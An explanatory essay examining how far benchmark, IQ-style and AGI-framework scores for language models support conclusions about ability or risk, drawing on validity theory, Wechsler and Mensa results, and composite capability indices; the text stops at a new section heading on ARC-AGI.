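# What performance on intelligence and creativity benchmarks shows about AI capability and risk

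## What must be true for a test score to support a conclusion about ability or risk?

Researchers measure artificial intelligence (AI) largely by giving it tests. Some come from psychology, such as IQ-style puzzles and exercises that ask for unusual uses of a household object, while others, such as the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, began as tests for machines. Companies, journalists and governments sometimes cite the scores as proof that machines rival people, and sometimes as proof that they lag far behind. People use both claims to argue about whether advanced AI is dangerous. Whether a score supports these conclusions depends on several intermediate inferences, which people seldom write down.

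Most of the systems tested are language models. Developers train a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. They then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. The resulting program takes in text, and often images, and replies with text.

### How a benchmark produces a score

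A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses a benchmark called GSM8K as its worked example. GSM8K's items are grade-school math word problems, and a model earns a point for each short answer that exactly matches the key. GSM8K's makers wanted to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. Psychologists call an ability like this, which nobody can observe directly, a construct.

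A score also depends on the harness, the software around the model during the test, which controls what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it has. In the original GSM8K experiments, the model had a calculator. A laboratory that leaves the calculator out is in effect running a somewhat different test. Comparing the model with people also requires a human baseline, which is a human result on the same items with some account of who those people were and how they took the test.

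Contamination, saturation and weak elicitation can each make a score misleading. A test is contaminated if the model was trained on its items or close copies of them. Models performed significantly worse on newly written questions in the style of GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination. A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) used a simple check for this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, excluding four of their 56 benchmarks because the best model and the median model were less than 0.05 apart on a normalised scale. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and settings to get a model's best performance. In an experiment that Bean and colleagues cite, Phuong and colleagues let models attempt the same tasks repeatedly and found the highest scores among responses that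 the models rarely produced. The models could do the tasks, but a single attempt would probably have suggested that they could not.

### From a score to a risk

Suppose a laboratory writes something called the Puzzle Test. It has 200 items, half of them sequences to continue (2, 6, 12, 20, 30, ?) and half of them syllogisms, and its makers say that it measures reasoning. A new model gets 180 right, and a group of volunteers averages 140. Someone who wants to get from there to a conclusion about danger has to hold something like the following:

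1. The model answered 180 of the 200 items correctly.
2. The model reasons well.
3. The model is able across a wide range of mental tasks.
4. The model is at or above human level.
5. In use, the model will have large effects that weaker systems would not have.
6. The model is dangerous.

None of these lines follows from the one above it without help, and the help needed is different each time.

To conclude from the 180 correct answers that the model reasons well, we need evidence that the puzzles require reasoning and that nothing else explains the result. *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, by Bean, Hafner and colleagues, compares the usual practice with LinkedIn's puzzle games, which tell players they are smarter than 95% of chief executives because they solved a sudoku quickly. A claim of wide ability needs results from many different tests and some knowledge of how those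 results correlate in models. The comparison with people depends on how motivated the volunteers were and how much time they had. If they were bored, unpaid and had twenty minutes, boredom and haste explain part of the 40-item gap.

Finding out how a system affects the world requires studying it in use, which researchers do much less often than they run tests. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a review of 84 academic and industry papers in which 83% of the evaluations covered technical performance, 30% included any human-centred evaluation and 15% combined the two. Danger depends on what the system tends to do without being asked, who can use it, what safeguards surround it, and how much more harm a person could do with it than without it, none of which a sequence puzzle measures.

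The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) makes a similar division. Claims about future or deployed behaviour need evidence that scores predict that behaviour, and a benchmark that gives the same score every time can still miss most of the ability it is meant to cover. Consistency is necessary, but it is not enough to support claims beyond line 1.

Each uncertain step in the argument lowers the confidence that the whole argument holds. A person who is 80% confident of each of the five steps, given the steps before it, should be about 33% confident that all five hold (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This 33% is not the probability that the model is dangerous, because the model may be dangerous for reasons the Puzzle Test didn't measure. If a step fails, the argument loses only the support that the test was supposed to give. An argument from a low score to safety depends on the reverse claim at each step and needs the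 same evidence for each one.

### Three accounts of construct validity

The inference from score to ability has the longest history. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is good evidence about the construct, here the ability being tested, and psychologists have disagreed for about seventy years about what it requires.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is the classic account of how to validate a test when, as with anxiety, no outside yardstick is clearly better than the test itself. They argue that a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a web of laws that tie it to other constructs and, at some points, to things we can observe. A test measures the construct to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test X that correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear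 they have failed an exam, .45 with their fraternity brothers' ratings of their tenseness, and .68 with an existing anxiety scale (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). X has almost no correlation with social class or career aims. These low correlations matter as much as the others because they make it fairly safe to reject the rival idea that X measures academic ambition.

On this view, validity comes in degrees, and researchers can sometimes put bounds on it. Suppose we define creativity as excluding knowledge. If a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16% of its reliable variation (.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. If it correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, then, tentatively, at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share would then lie between 36% and 84%, and Cronbach and Meehl expected further studies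 to narrow this wide range.

According to the web, models that do well on the Puzzle Test should also do well on other tests of reasoning, even in a quite different format, and its ranking of models should resemble the rankings from those tests more than the ranking from a test of factual recall. Cronbach and Meehl also say that a test is a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork along with the score, and a poor one if coaching improves only the score. So if a developer trained a model on ten thousand sequence puzzles and its Puzzle Test score jumped, but it got no better at handling contracts and proofs, the score would have become weak evidence of reasoning.

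Desai and colleagues tried this sort of check on real benchmarks. They ran 53 models on their 56 benchmarks, removed those with saturation or formatting problems, and compared how the remaining 48 ranked the models. Two reasoning tests should rank models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. Similarly, a single underlying trait predicted the models' individual answers to reasoning and knowledge items about as well as two separate traits did. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests), a shared answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

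They also found a benchmark that seems mislabeled. BBQ is a test of social bias, but its accuracy scores ranked models in an order closer to that of reasoning tests than to that of other bias tests. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or merely because it reasons badly.

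This may undermine reasoning benchmarks less than it first appears to. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not subtract the effect of general ability, which may drive performance on many tests at once. The open models in their sample ranged from half a billion to 685 billion parameters. If the larger ones are better at nearly everything, reasoning and knowledge scores would rise together even if every test measured exactly what it was meant to. Still, a high rank on a reasoning benchmark does not by itself distinguish good reasoning from wide knowledge, though many readers assume it does.

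In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick argues that validity belongs to how people interpret and use a score, rather than to the test itself. He names two threats to validity. A test may leave out important parts of the construct, or it may measure things unrelated to it. Unrelated factors can make a test too hard, as when a poor reader fails a test of subject knowledge, or too easy, as when a candidate in a reading test already knows the passage. Knowing the passage in advance is very close to contamination, though Messick was writing in 1995 about human candidates.

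Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* recommends writing out the inferences and assumptions that lead from the answers to the proposed conclusion, then examining each one. More ambitious claims need more support. The claim that a model is good at sequences and syllogisms needs little evidence beyond the Puzzle Test itself. The claim that it reasons well needs evidence about kinds of reasoning the test leaves out, such as planning or weighing conflicting testimony. Letting the model approve loans without supervision is a use of the score, and Kane holds that validating an interpretation does not validate a use based on it. Conversely, a bank could have good reasons not to use the model this way even if the claim that it reasons well is valid.

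*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes a simpler criterion. A test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. For the Puzzle Test, this means asking whether the models do anything that can properly be called reasoning, and whether differences in that reasoning caused the differences in score. A network of correlations would not settle this. Better evidence might come from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the internal parts of a neural network do. If researchers could find the parts that carry out inference, disable them, and see the Puzzle Test score collapse while factual recall stayed the same, they would have good initial evidence for the causal claim.

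### Which account suits language models?

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues for Cronbach and Meehl's account of construct validity. The paper objects that the causal account requires too much. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an inner attribute, and interpretability researchers have mostly identified mechanisms for narrow things such as the location of Paris, the Golden Gate Bridge or addition. If nobody could speak of a model's abilities until such work succeeded, people would lose language they find useful for describing and predicting what models do. The paper also objects that Messick and Kane explain how to defend inferences from a score but offer little help in working out what "reasoning" means, which is the contested question for language models.

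Freiesleben points out that psychologists can rarely give the same people dozens of tests, which limits their evidence about how scores on different tests relate, whereas researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same model.

Freiesleben proposes setting out the web before building the test, and suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. The theory has three layers: narrow tasks such as continuing a sequence, broad capabilities such as reasoning, and a general factor at the top that summarises how far the capabilities rise and fall together. Researchers would build and check a benchmark for each narrow task, combine the results into a weighted reasoning score, and then see whether that score relates to scores for other capabilities as the theory predicts, for example positively to working memory and hardly at all to emotional intelligence. The Puzzle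 Test has two kinds of task, so it would supply only part of such a score.

This is a theory of people, and Freiesleben grants that the web for models may turn out differently, but argues that starting from the human one keeps the word "reasoning" close to what readers will take it to mean. That seems right about the word, but it doesn't settle whether models' abilities are related in the way people's are. Some studies suggest that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. That combination would be odd in a person, but in a model it could be either the sign of a bad benchmark or a real feature of models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, on the ground that benchmark design is still immature. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it can't establish which explanation is true in a given case.

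The causal account is stronger here than Freiesleben allows. Freiesleben quotes Borsboom's objection that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size", and the rankings that Desai and colleagues collected illustrate the problem, since model size alone might produce much of the pattern. Freiesleben answers that if causal structure exists, correlations will follow from it, so agreement with the web is at least a necessary condition. That is right, but meeting a necessary condition does not show that a test is valid. Researchers can also alter a model's internal parts in ways that nobody could try on a human volunteer, which makes the causal question easier to study in machines than in people. Some psychologists still defend the causal view. *Rethinking psychological measurement*, by Higgins, Kaplan and colleagues, follows Borsboom in tying validity to measurement and causation,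 and does not treat the acceptability of other uses of a score as part of validity.

Kane's account suits the later steps of the chain, which are uses of a score or close to it. A regulator can't work out what to do with a score of 180 out of 200 from a network of abilities or a cause inside the model. Freiesleben makes a similar concession, that the network account would benefit from Kane's tradition when the legal or ethical implications of scores are at issue. Freiesleben also reports a proposal to treat the accounts as complementary, in which the network gives the construct its meaning, the argument governs its use, and a causal reading is added where the evidence permits. For a chain that begins with puzzles and ends with risk, combining the accounts in this way seems better than using one throughout.

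### What benchmark makers do in practice

All three accounts require a written definition of the ability. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) distinguish the loose background idea, the explicit definition, the instrument and the resulting measurements. They observe that AI researchers appear to go straight from the loose idea to the instrument without defining it explicitly.

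To count such lapses, Bean and colleagues began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search for benchmarks and language models narrowed these to 2,189, and GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers read the remaining papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers coded each paper using a fixed set of questions about the ability, the tasks, the scoring and the claims.

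About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness". 12.3% of the benchmarks took all their items from readily available data, and another 27.0% did so in part. The reviewers illustrate the problem with a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its writers chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a score on it would not predict performance with larger numbers. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so it is unclear how many reported leads were due to chance. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 32.4% compared the results with a human baseline.

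These figures are somewhat uncertain. Two reviewers coded the same paper in only 46 cases, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. A paper that omits a definition or an error bar may still describe a good test, but it doesn't give readers enough evidence to tell.

To address these gaps, Bean and colleagues ask benchmark makers to define the ability and its limits, keep other skills (such as following a strict output format) from affecting the score, sample items from the whole range of the task, and disclose the weaknesses of any data they reuse. They also ask them to check for contamination and hold some items back, compare models statistically, study the errors that models make, and argue explicitly that the benchmark measures what it is meant to. They judge GSM8K a generally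 valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but want greater clarity when people extend the result to "logical reasoning".

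## Can an AI system be given an IQ or a single intelligence score?

An IQ indicates how a test score ranks among the scores of a particular group of people. News sites now quote IQs for language models, and many readers will take "IQ 145" as a broader claim about general intelligence.

To produce one, psychologists first give the test to a norm group, a large sample meant to represent the population, usually within one age band. They work out the group's average raw score and its standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average. Then they rescale the scores so that the average becomes 100 and each standard deviation becomes 15 points. Suppose the volunteers who took the Puzzle Test were a proper norm group, with an average of 140 and a standard deviation of 20. The model that got 180 items right is two standard deviations above average:

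IQ = 100 + 15 × (180 − 140) / 20 = 130

If the scores follow a bell curve, the model scored higher than about 97.7% of the group, roughly the 98th percentile. If the volunteers' scores had varied more, with a standard deviation of 40, the same 180 answers would give the model an IQ of 115 and put it at the 84th percentile.

Very high IQ scores are less certain than they look. On a bell curve, about one person in 740 scores 145 or more, and about one in 2,300 scores 150 or more. A norm group of 2,000 people would contain only about one person who scores 150 or more, so the scale at that level depends mostly on the assumption that scores follow the curve.

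### Scores on published and unpublished tests

Many of the quoted IQs come from TrackingAI, an independent website. It gives models the Mensa Norway test, a timed set of pattern puzzles that anyone can take online, and its own unpublished "Offline Test". In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 136 on the Mensa test (99th percentile) and 116 on the unpublished one (86th percentile), according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*. TAO Daily reports scores on the same two tests of 95 and 64 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and 106 and 97 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

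Contamination is an obvious possible explanation, since the Mensa puzzles are online. But the unpublished test may also be harder, or its conversion to IQ may be less accurate. If it were harder by a fixed amount, every model should lose about the same number of points, but these three lost 20, 31 and 9. Differences in exposure to the puzzles could plausibly explain that variation, but so could luck, and three pairs of scores are too few to tell.

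Scores on the published test have kept rising. In 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro reached 150, according to CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test*. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here*, from May 2026, lists the same model at 145 on TrackingAI's Mensa ranking, level with Grok-4.20 Expert Mode and ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 141. The five-point difference between the reports matters because a score of 150 is about three times rarer among people than 145.

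### The Wechsler scales and the jagged profile

The Mensa test covers only pattern puzzles. The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which psychologists use in clinics, groups a wider range of subtests into indices, each with an average score of 100. *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (2024) compared generative models with the norms for people aged 25 to 29. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, 2026) reports Wechsler results for six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that were current in 2024. Clinical psychologists scored the answers. The researchers left out the subtests that require drawing or moving blocks, so they could not compute an index for processing speed.

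The models scored between 114 and 145 on verbal comprehension and between 139 and 150 on working memory. On perceptual reasoning, which uses pictures, five of the six scored between 50 and 58, below the 1st percentile. The sixth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 81, at the 10th percentile. People call this pattern a jagged profile, with some abilities far above the human level and others far below it.

A single score would hide how uneven GPT-4 Turbo's results were. Its three indices were 136, 150 and 50, which average 112, about the 79th percentile. A person with that average is usually somewhat above average at most things, whereas GPT-4 Turbo was exceptional at two of the three abilities measured and nearly incapable of the other.

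These results are now out of date, and the visual gap has narrowed a lot. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues also wrote new tests modelled on the Wechsler tests, with much harder items, and gave them to six versions of Google's Gemini. One test presents balanced scales, and the task is to work out what would balance another. From Gemini 1.5 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy on this test rose from 46.2% to 97.4% when the scales were described in words, and from 30.8% to 97.4% when they were drawn. Accuracy also rose from 28.9% to 80.0% on completing visual patterns, and from 53.1% to 79.6% on finding the missing part of a picture.

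Galatzer-Levy and colleagues interpret the slower visual progress as a sign of "fundamental architectural limitations" in the models, but their results only weakly support this. The newest Gemini did equally well on the scales that use words and those that use drawings, and it scored 16 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on identifying missing parts. The researchers mention insufficient visual training data as an alternative explanation, which fits such rapid gains at least as well.

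### Does the test measure the same thing in a machine?

The working memory scores raise a different problem. In the Digit Span subtest, an examiner reads out digits and the person repeats them, sometimes backwards. This is hard for people because they have to remember the digits, but a language model has them in its input and can consult them while it answers.

Psychologists have a formal condition for comparing groups on a test, called measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, explain it with a simple model of how an ability produces a score:

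X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the score on an item or subtest and ξ is the ability. The loading λ is how strongly the score depends on ability, α is the score at an ability of zero, and ε is noise. A test is invariant if people and models with the same ability have the same distribution of scores. In this simple model, that requires α, λ and the distribution of the noise to be the same for both groups. A weaker version requires only the loadings to be the same, but then a difference in average scores could come from α rather than ability.

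Wechsler subtests have an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. If we ignore noise and write a person's Digit Span score as 10 + 3ξ, where ξ is working memory in standard deviations from the average, a score of 19 means working memory three standard deviations above average. For models, the general formula α + λξ might instead have a baseline α of 19 and a loading λ of 0, because the digits remain available to the model. A model would then score 19 whatever its working memory was like. All six models that Galatzer-Levy and colleagues report scored 19. That doesn't prove the loading is zero, but it shows how a top score could carry almost no information about working memory.

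Sühr and colleagues estimated loadings for the personality questionnaire item "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Among 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so that trait explained about 36% (0.60 squared) of the variation in answers. They then gave GPT-4 the questionnaire 100 times, with randomness in its replies. The loading on open-mindedness was 0.25, so the trait explained only about 6% of the variation, and the item loaded almost equally on neuroticism (0.24). A weakness of this comparison is that it treats 100 runs of one model as if they were 100 people, a choice Sühr and colleagues call disputable. They also had to drop 18 items because GPT-4's answers to them never varied.

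Other work on personality tests supports the same conclusion. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reviews a study in which three models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Their answers lacked the five-trait structure found in human answers, even where the usual index of consistency was acceptable. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave personality and risk-taking measures to 56 models and concluded that the apparent profiles came largely from the instruments.

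Intelligence is different from personality, though, and ability tests have right answers. Much of the evidence about abilities comes from comparing which items people and models get wrong.

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested language models with Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a 3-by-3 grid. People averaged 81% on grids of drawn figures in an earlier study. Nine volunteers averaged 43% on grids of letters and symbols when they chose from eight options. The models did better with symbols than with drawings. If both versions measured one ability in the same way in both groups, the version that was harder for people should also have been harder for models. But the two versions used different puzzles, and nine volunteers is very few, so the reversal is suggestive at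 most.

In another task from Haznitrama and colleagues, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already ruled out. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the record, yet several scored near zero on the hard version with pictures. The researchers conclude that people have trouble remembering, whereas models struggle to manipulate information they already have. But GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when text accompanied the picture, so it may mostly have had trouble reading the picture.

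Evidence is mixed on whether models and people find the same problems difficult. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared errors on six tests of reading graphs and found that the models' pattern of errors differed reliably from people's. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) reviews a 2024 study in which Mistral and Llama models did worse as Raven puzzles grew more complex, much as people do. It also reviews letter puzzles with a shuffled alphabet, where the models' scores fell significantly and people did better than any of them. Models also estimate poorly what people find difficult. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), GPT-5's difficulty estimates correlated only 0.34 with the real difficulty of exam items, and models agreed more with each other than with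 the human results.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), however, tested 46 open models on everyday reasoning problems and found that they often failed on the same items as people. The fairly small model gemma-4-12b matched individual participants' answers as closely as the participants matched each other in 15 of 22 combinations of problem type and prompt format. We would expect shared errors like these if a test measured the same thing in people and models, though they don't prove a shared mechanism. Researchers probably have to check each human test separately to see whether it transfers to models.

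### Should AI have its own tests?

Sühr and colleagues argue against using human tests to attribute human traits to models. They compare the practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The device may return a number, but a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot had died. The items in a human test were calibrated on people, and the trait it measures may not exist in a model in any recognisable form. The researchers also think the practice does harm, because headlines about a model passing the bar exam encourage misplaced trust. Their example is three lawyers whom a US judge sanctioned for citing cases that an AI had invented.

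Sühr and colleagues instead propose finding the dimensions along which models differ and building tests for those. Researchers have an advantage here because they can change a model's training data or the order of the answer options and see how the score changes. But Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that calibrating the tests requires a population of models, and nobody has settled what that population is. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, but many are variants of a few originals.

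Researchers who still use human tests defend them for several reasons. According to PsyPost, a high score on a medical or legal exam may show only recall, so scientists use cognitive tests to assess abstract reasoning. Haznitrama and colleagues add that neuropsychologists designed their tests to isolate particular functions, which helps to locate a failure. Human norms also don't change as models improve. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues normed their new tests against Gemini 1.5 Flash instead, and they already expect the tests to be too easy for future models.

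*What AI scores while we can still keep score*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, converts contest results to IQs by how rare they are among people. About 7,000 Americans a year qualify for the AIME, a selective mathematics contest, out of a birth cohort of about 4.1 million. That is roughly 1 in 600, the rarity of an IQ of 144. A perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad converts to 177, and AI systems achieved perfect scores in July 2026 under the same official grading as the human contestants. That result is impressive with or without the conversion, which is doubtful because most of the cohort never trains for these contests, so rarity reflects interest and coaching as well as talent.

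Both sides are right about different claims. A model that cannot find the missing part of a picture has a real limitation, even if the test was written for people. Saying that its "perceptual reasoning" is at the 1st percentile also assumes that the test measures the same trait in models and people. That assumption needs the evidence Sühr and colleagues ask for, which nobody has supplied for most ability tests.

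### An AGI score from ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) attempts a broader measure than an IQ test. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It derives ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities and weights each at 10%. The framework is a list of tasks that anyone can use to grade a system by hand, and a total of 100% means AGI.

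| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

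The score for memory storage is zero, even though chatbots contain many facts, because this domain covers learning new things and keeping them, such as an address mentioned earlier in the day or the plot of a film shown last weekend. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so it doesn't learn from a conversation as a person would. Developers partly make up for this by giving the model very long inputs or letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they hide the weakness. Whether to count them depends on the purpose of the assessment, and they should count if the purpose is to find out what a complete system can do.

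The total also depends heavily on the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth, and they grant that other choices could be reasonable. If we double the weight of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics to 20% each, the other seven domains share the remaining 40%, or about 5.7% each. GPT-5's results in those seven, as fractions of full marks, add up to 2.8, so its score becomes 0.20 × (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) + 0.057 × 2.8, or 74%. Doubling the weight of the three memory domains instead gives 44%.

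| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 27% | 57% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics doubled | 41% | 74% |
| The three memory domains doubled | 24% | 44% |
| Geometric mean of the ten domains | 0% | 0% |

The last row gives the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten results multiplied together, so a zero anywhere makes the whole score zero. This follows an analogy by Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare a mind to an engine whose power is limited by its weakest parts. In an ordinary average, strength in mathematics can make up for a missing memory. But the geometric mean hides all the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and no memory storage would still be badly impaired, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

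In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year. In August 2026, their website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the project offers no score for any 2026 model. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd guesses that GPT-5.4 with agent software around it would do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, but doubts that it would reach 100% on every domain. Newer models have since appeared.

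### What a general factor means for people and for models

Combining scores for different abilities into one number loses less information when the abilities rise and fall together, as they do in people. Someone who is above average at vocabulary tends to be above average at matrix puzzles too, and psychologists summarise these correlations as a general factor.

The general factor describes differences between people. Height, arm length and shoe size also rise together across a population, and a statistician could extract a "body size" factor from them, but that wouldn't show that a single organ controls size. Similarly, we can't learn how any one mind works from the general factor alone. If everyone had identical abilities, they could all still think, but there would be no differences to correlate and so no factor.

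Researchers can run the same calculation on AI models instead of people. Haznitrama and colleagues did so for 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a general factor. This is compatible with the jagged profile. If three models scored 40, 60 and 80 on knowledge and 5, 10 and 15 on memory, the two sets of scores would be perfectly correlated, yet all three models would be much weaker at memory. A general factor shows that models which lead in one area tend to lead in others, but not whether any model has a balanced set of abilities or how it compares with people.

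The most likely explanation of the factor is also different. It is the size of the models and the computing power used to train them, which may also explain the similar rankings that Desai and colleagues found. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate size from ability using the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the performance that model size predicted. So size accounts for some of the shared pattern, but much of it remains.

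A standard factor analysis of these scores found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. Kearns's "structured capabilities model" instead lets an AI system's size influence its underlying abilities, and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, flat near guessing level and near full marks. With these changes, three factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

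The S-shaped curve seems to explain most of this change. In the thesis, a version of the model with the curve but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). Kearns presents the change as the removal of a factor that was mostly a stand-in for size, but all three factors in the full model still correlated with size. The number of "abilities" that an analysis finds in models can evidently depend on a technical assumption about the shape of a curve.

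Kearns also tested how well the method predicts scores. For each task, Kearns estimated models' abilities from the other 18 tasks, fitted how those abilities related to the lowest 80% of scores on the remaining task, and then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method that summarises the benchmarks without allowing for measurement error and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. Kearns's method beat the rival on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and a single task, on temporal sequences, accounts for about 70% of it. The comparison with size is more useful because it shows that a model's scores on other tasks predict its performance on a new task much better than its number of parameters does.

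Sühr and colleagues warn against calling such a factor intelligence. If existing benchmarks mostly reflect training compute, a new benchmark whose scores correlate with theirs may reflect it too. This makes little difference to a buyer choosing between models, who only needs a good predictor, but it matters more to someone who wants to conclude that a model thinks as people do.

### Composite indices

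Several organisations now combine benchmark scores into one number. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, gave GPT-5 a score of 150.0, GPT-5.5 Pro 161.7 and Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, 162.5. These scores are not IQ points. GPT-5's score is exactly 150 and has no margin of error, which suggests that Epoch AI fixed the scale there. The margin of error for GPT-5.5 Pro runs from about 159 to 165, so Claude Fable 5's lead of less than a point could easily be due to chance. The rise of about 12 points since GPT-5 is well outside that margin.

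AI IQ, a website by the engineer and investor Ryan Shea, estimates IQs for AI models from benchmark scores instead of an IQ test. According to VentureBeat, the site groups 12 benchmarks under abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning, converts each score to an "implied IQ" with curves that Shea calibrated by hand, and averages the four groups. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored near 136. The conversion uses no norm group, so it is unclear which population the score compares the model with, or what percentile it represents. A year earlier, o3 had scored 136 on the Mensa test, but the matching scores do not show that the two models are equally able.

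Every composite score weights its parts, even when its makers don't choose the weights. Sühr and colleagues point out that MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. In a plain average over the questions, law counts almost six times as much as chemistry, so training that improves a model's accuracy in law raises its score far more than the same improvement in chemistry would.

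### The average adult or the skilled adult?

An IQ compares a test-taker with everyone in an age band, which is the wrong comparison for many purposes. If the median bookkeeper keeps accounts better than 95% of adults, that bookkeeper would score about 125 on an IQ-style scale of bookkeeping. A model that scored 115 would do better than 84% of adults but worse than most bookkeepers.

In discussing AGI, Todd points out that people usually hire someone who specialises in the job, rather than someone at random. The "levels of AGI" that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 compare systems with skilled adults. As Todd summarises them, the levels depend on how many kinds of non-physical task a system can do and how well it does them. A "competent" AGI performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of tasks, an "expert" AGI performs at the 90th, and a superintelligent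 AI outperforms everyone. The 2025 update of the researchers' paper placed current systems at "emerging", the level below competent.

In 2026, Todd agreed that AI was not yet AGI because its profile of abilities was still jagged. Models were at expert level on coding tasks of several hours, but worse than almost all adults at managing anything longer than a couple of days and at learning from experience over longer periods. Such details go out of date quickly, but the mix of strengths and weaknesses shows why neither standard works for every ability. Beating the average adult is a low bar in mathematics or law, which most adults have never learned, while almost any healthy adult can serve as the standard for remembering what happened yesterday.

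Either standard also has to specify the test conditions. A reader commenting on Todd's essay points out that an expert is far better at mathematics with pencil and paper than without, and better still with Mathematica software. A skilled adult's percentile therefore means little without knowing which tools and how much time the adult had.

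## What did low scores on the first ARC-AGI puzzles show about the distance from human reasoning?

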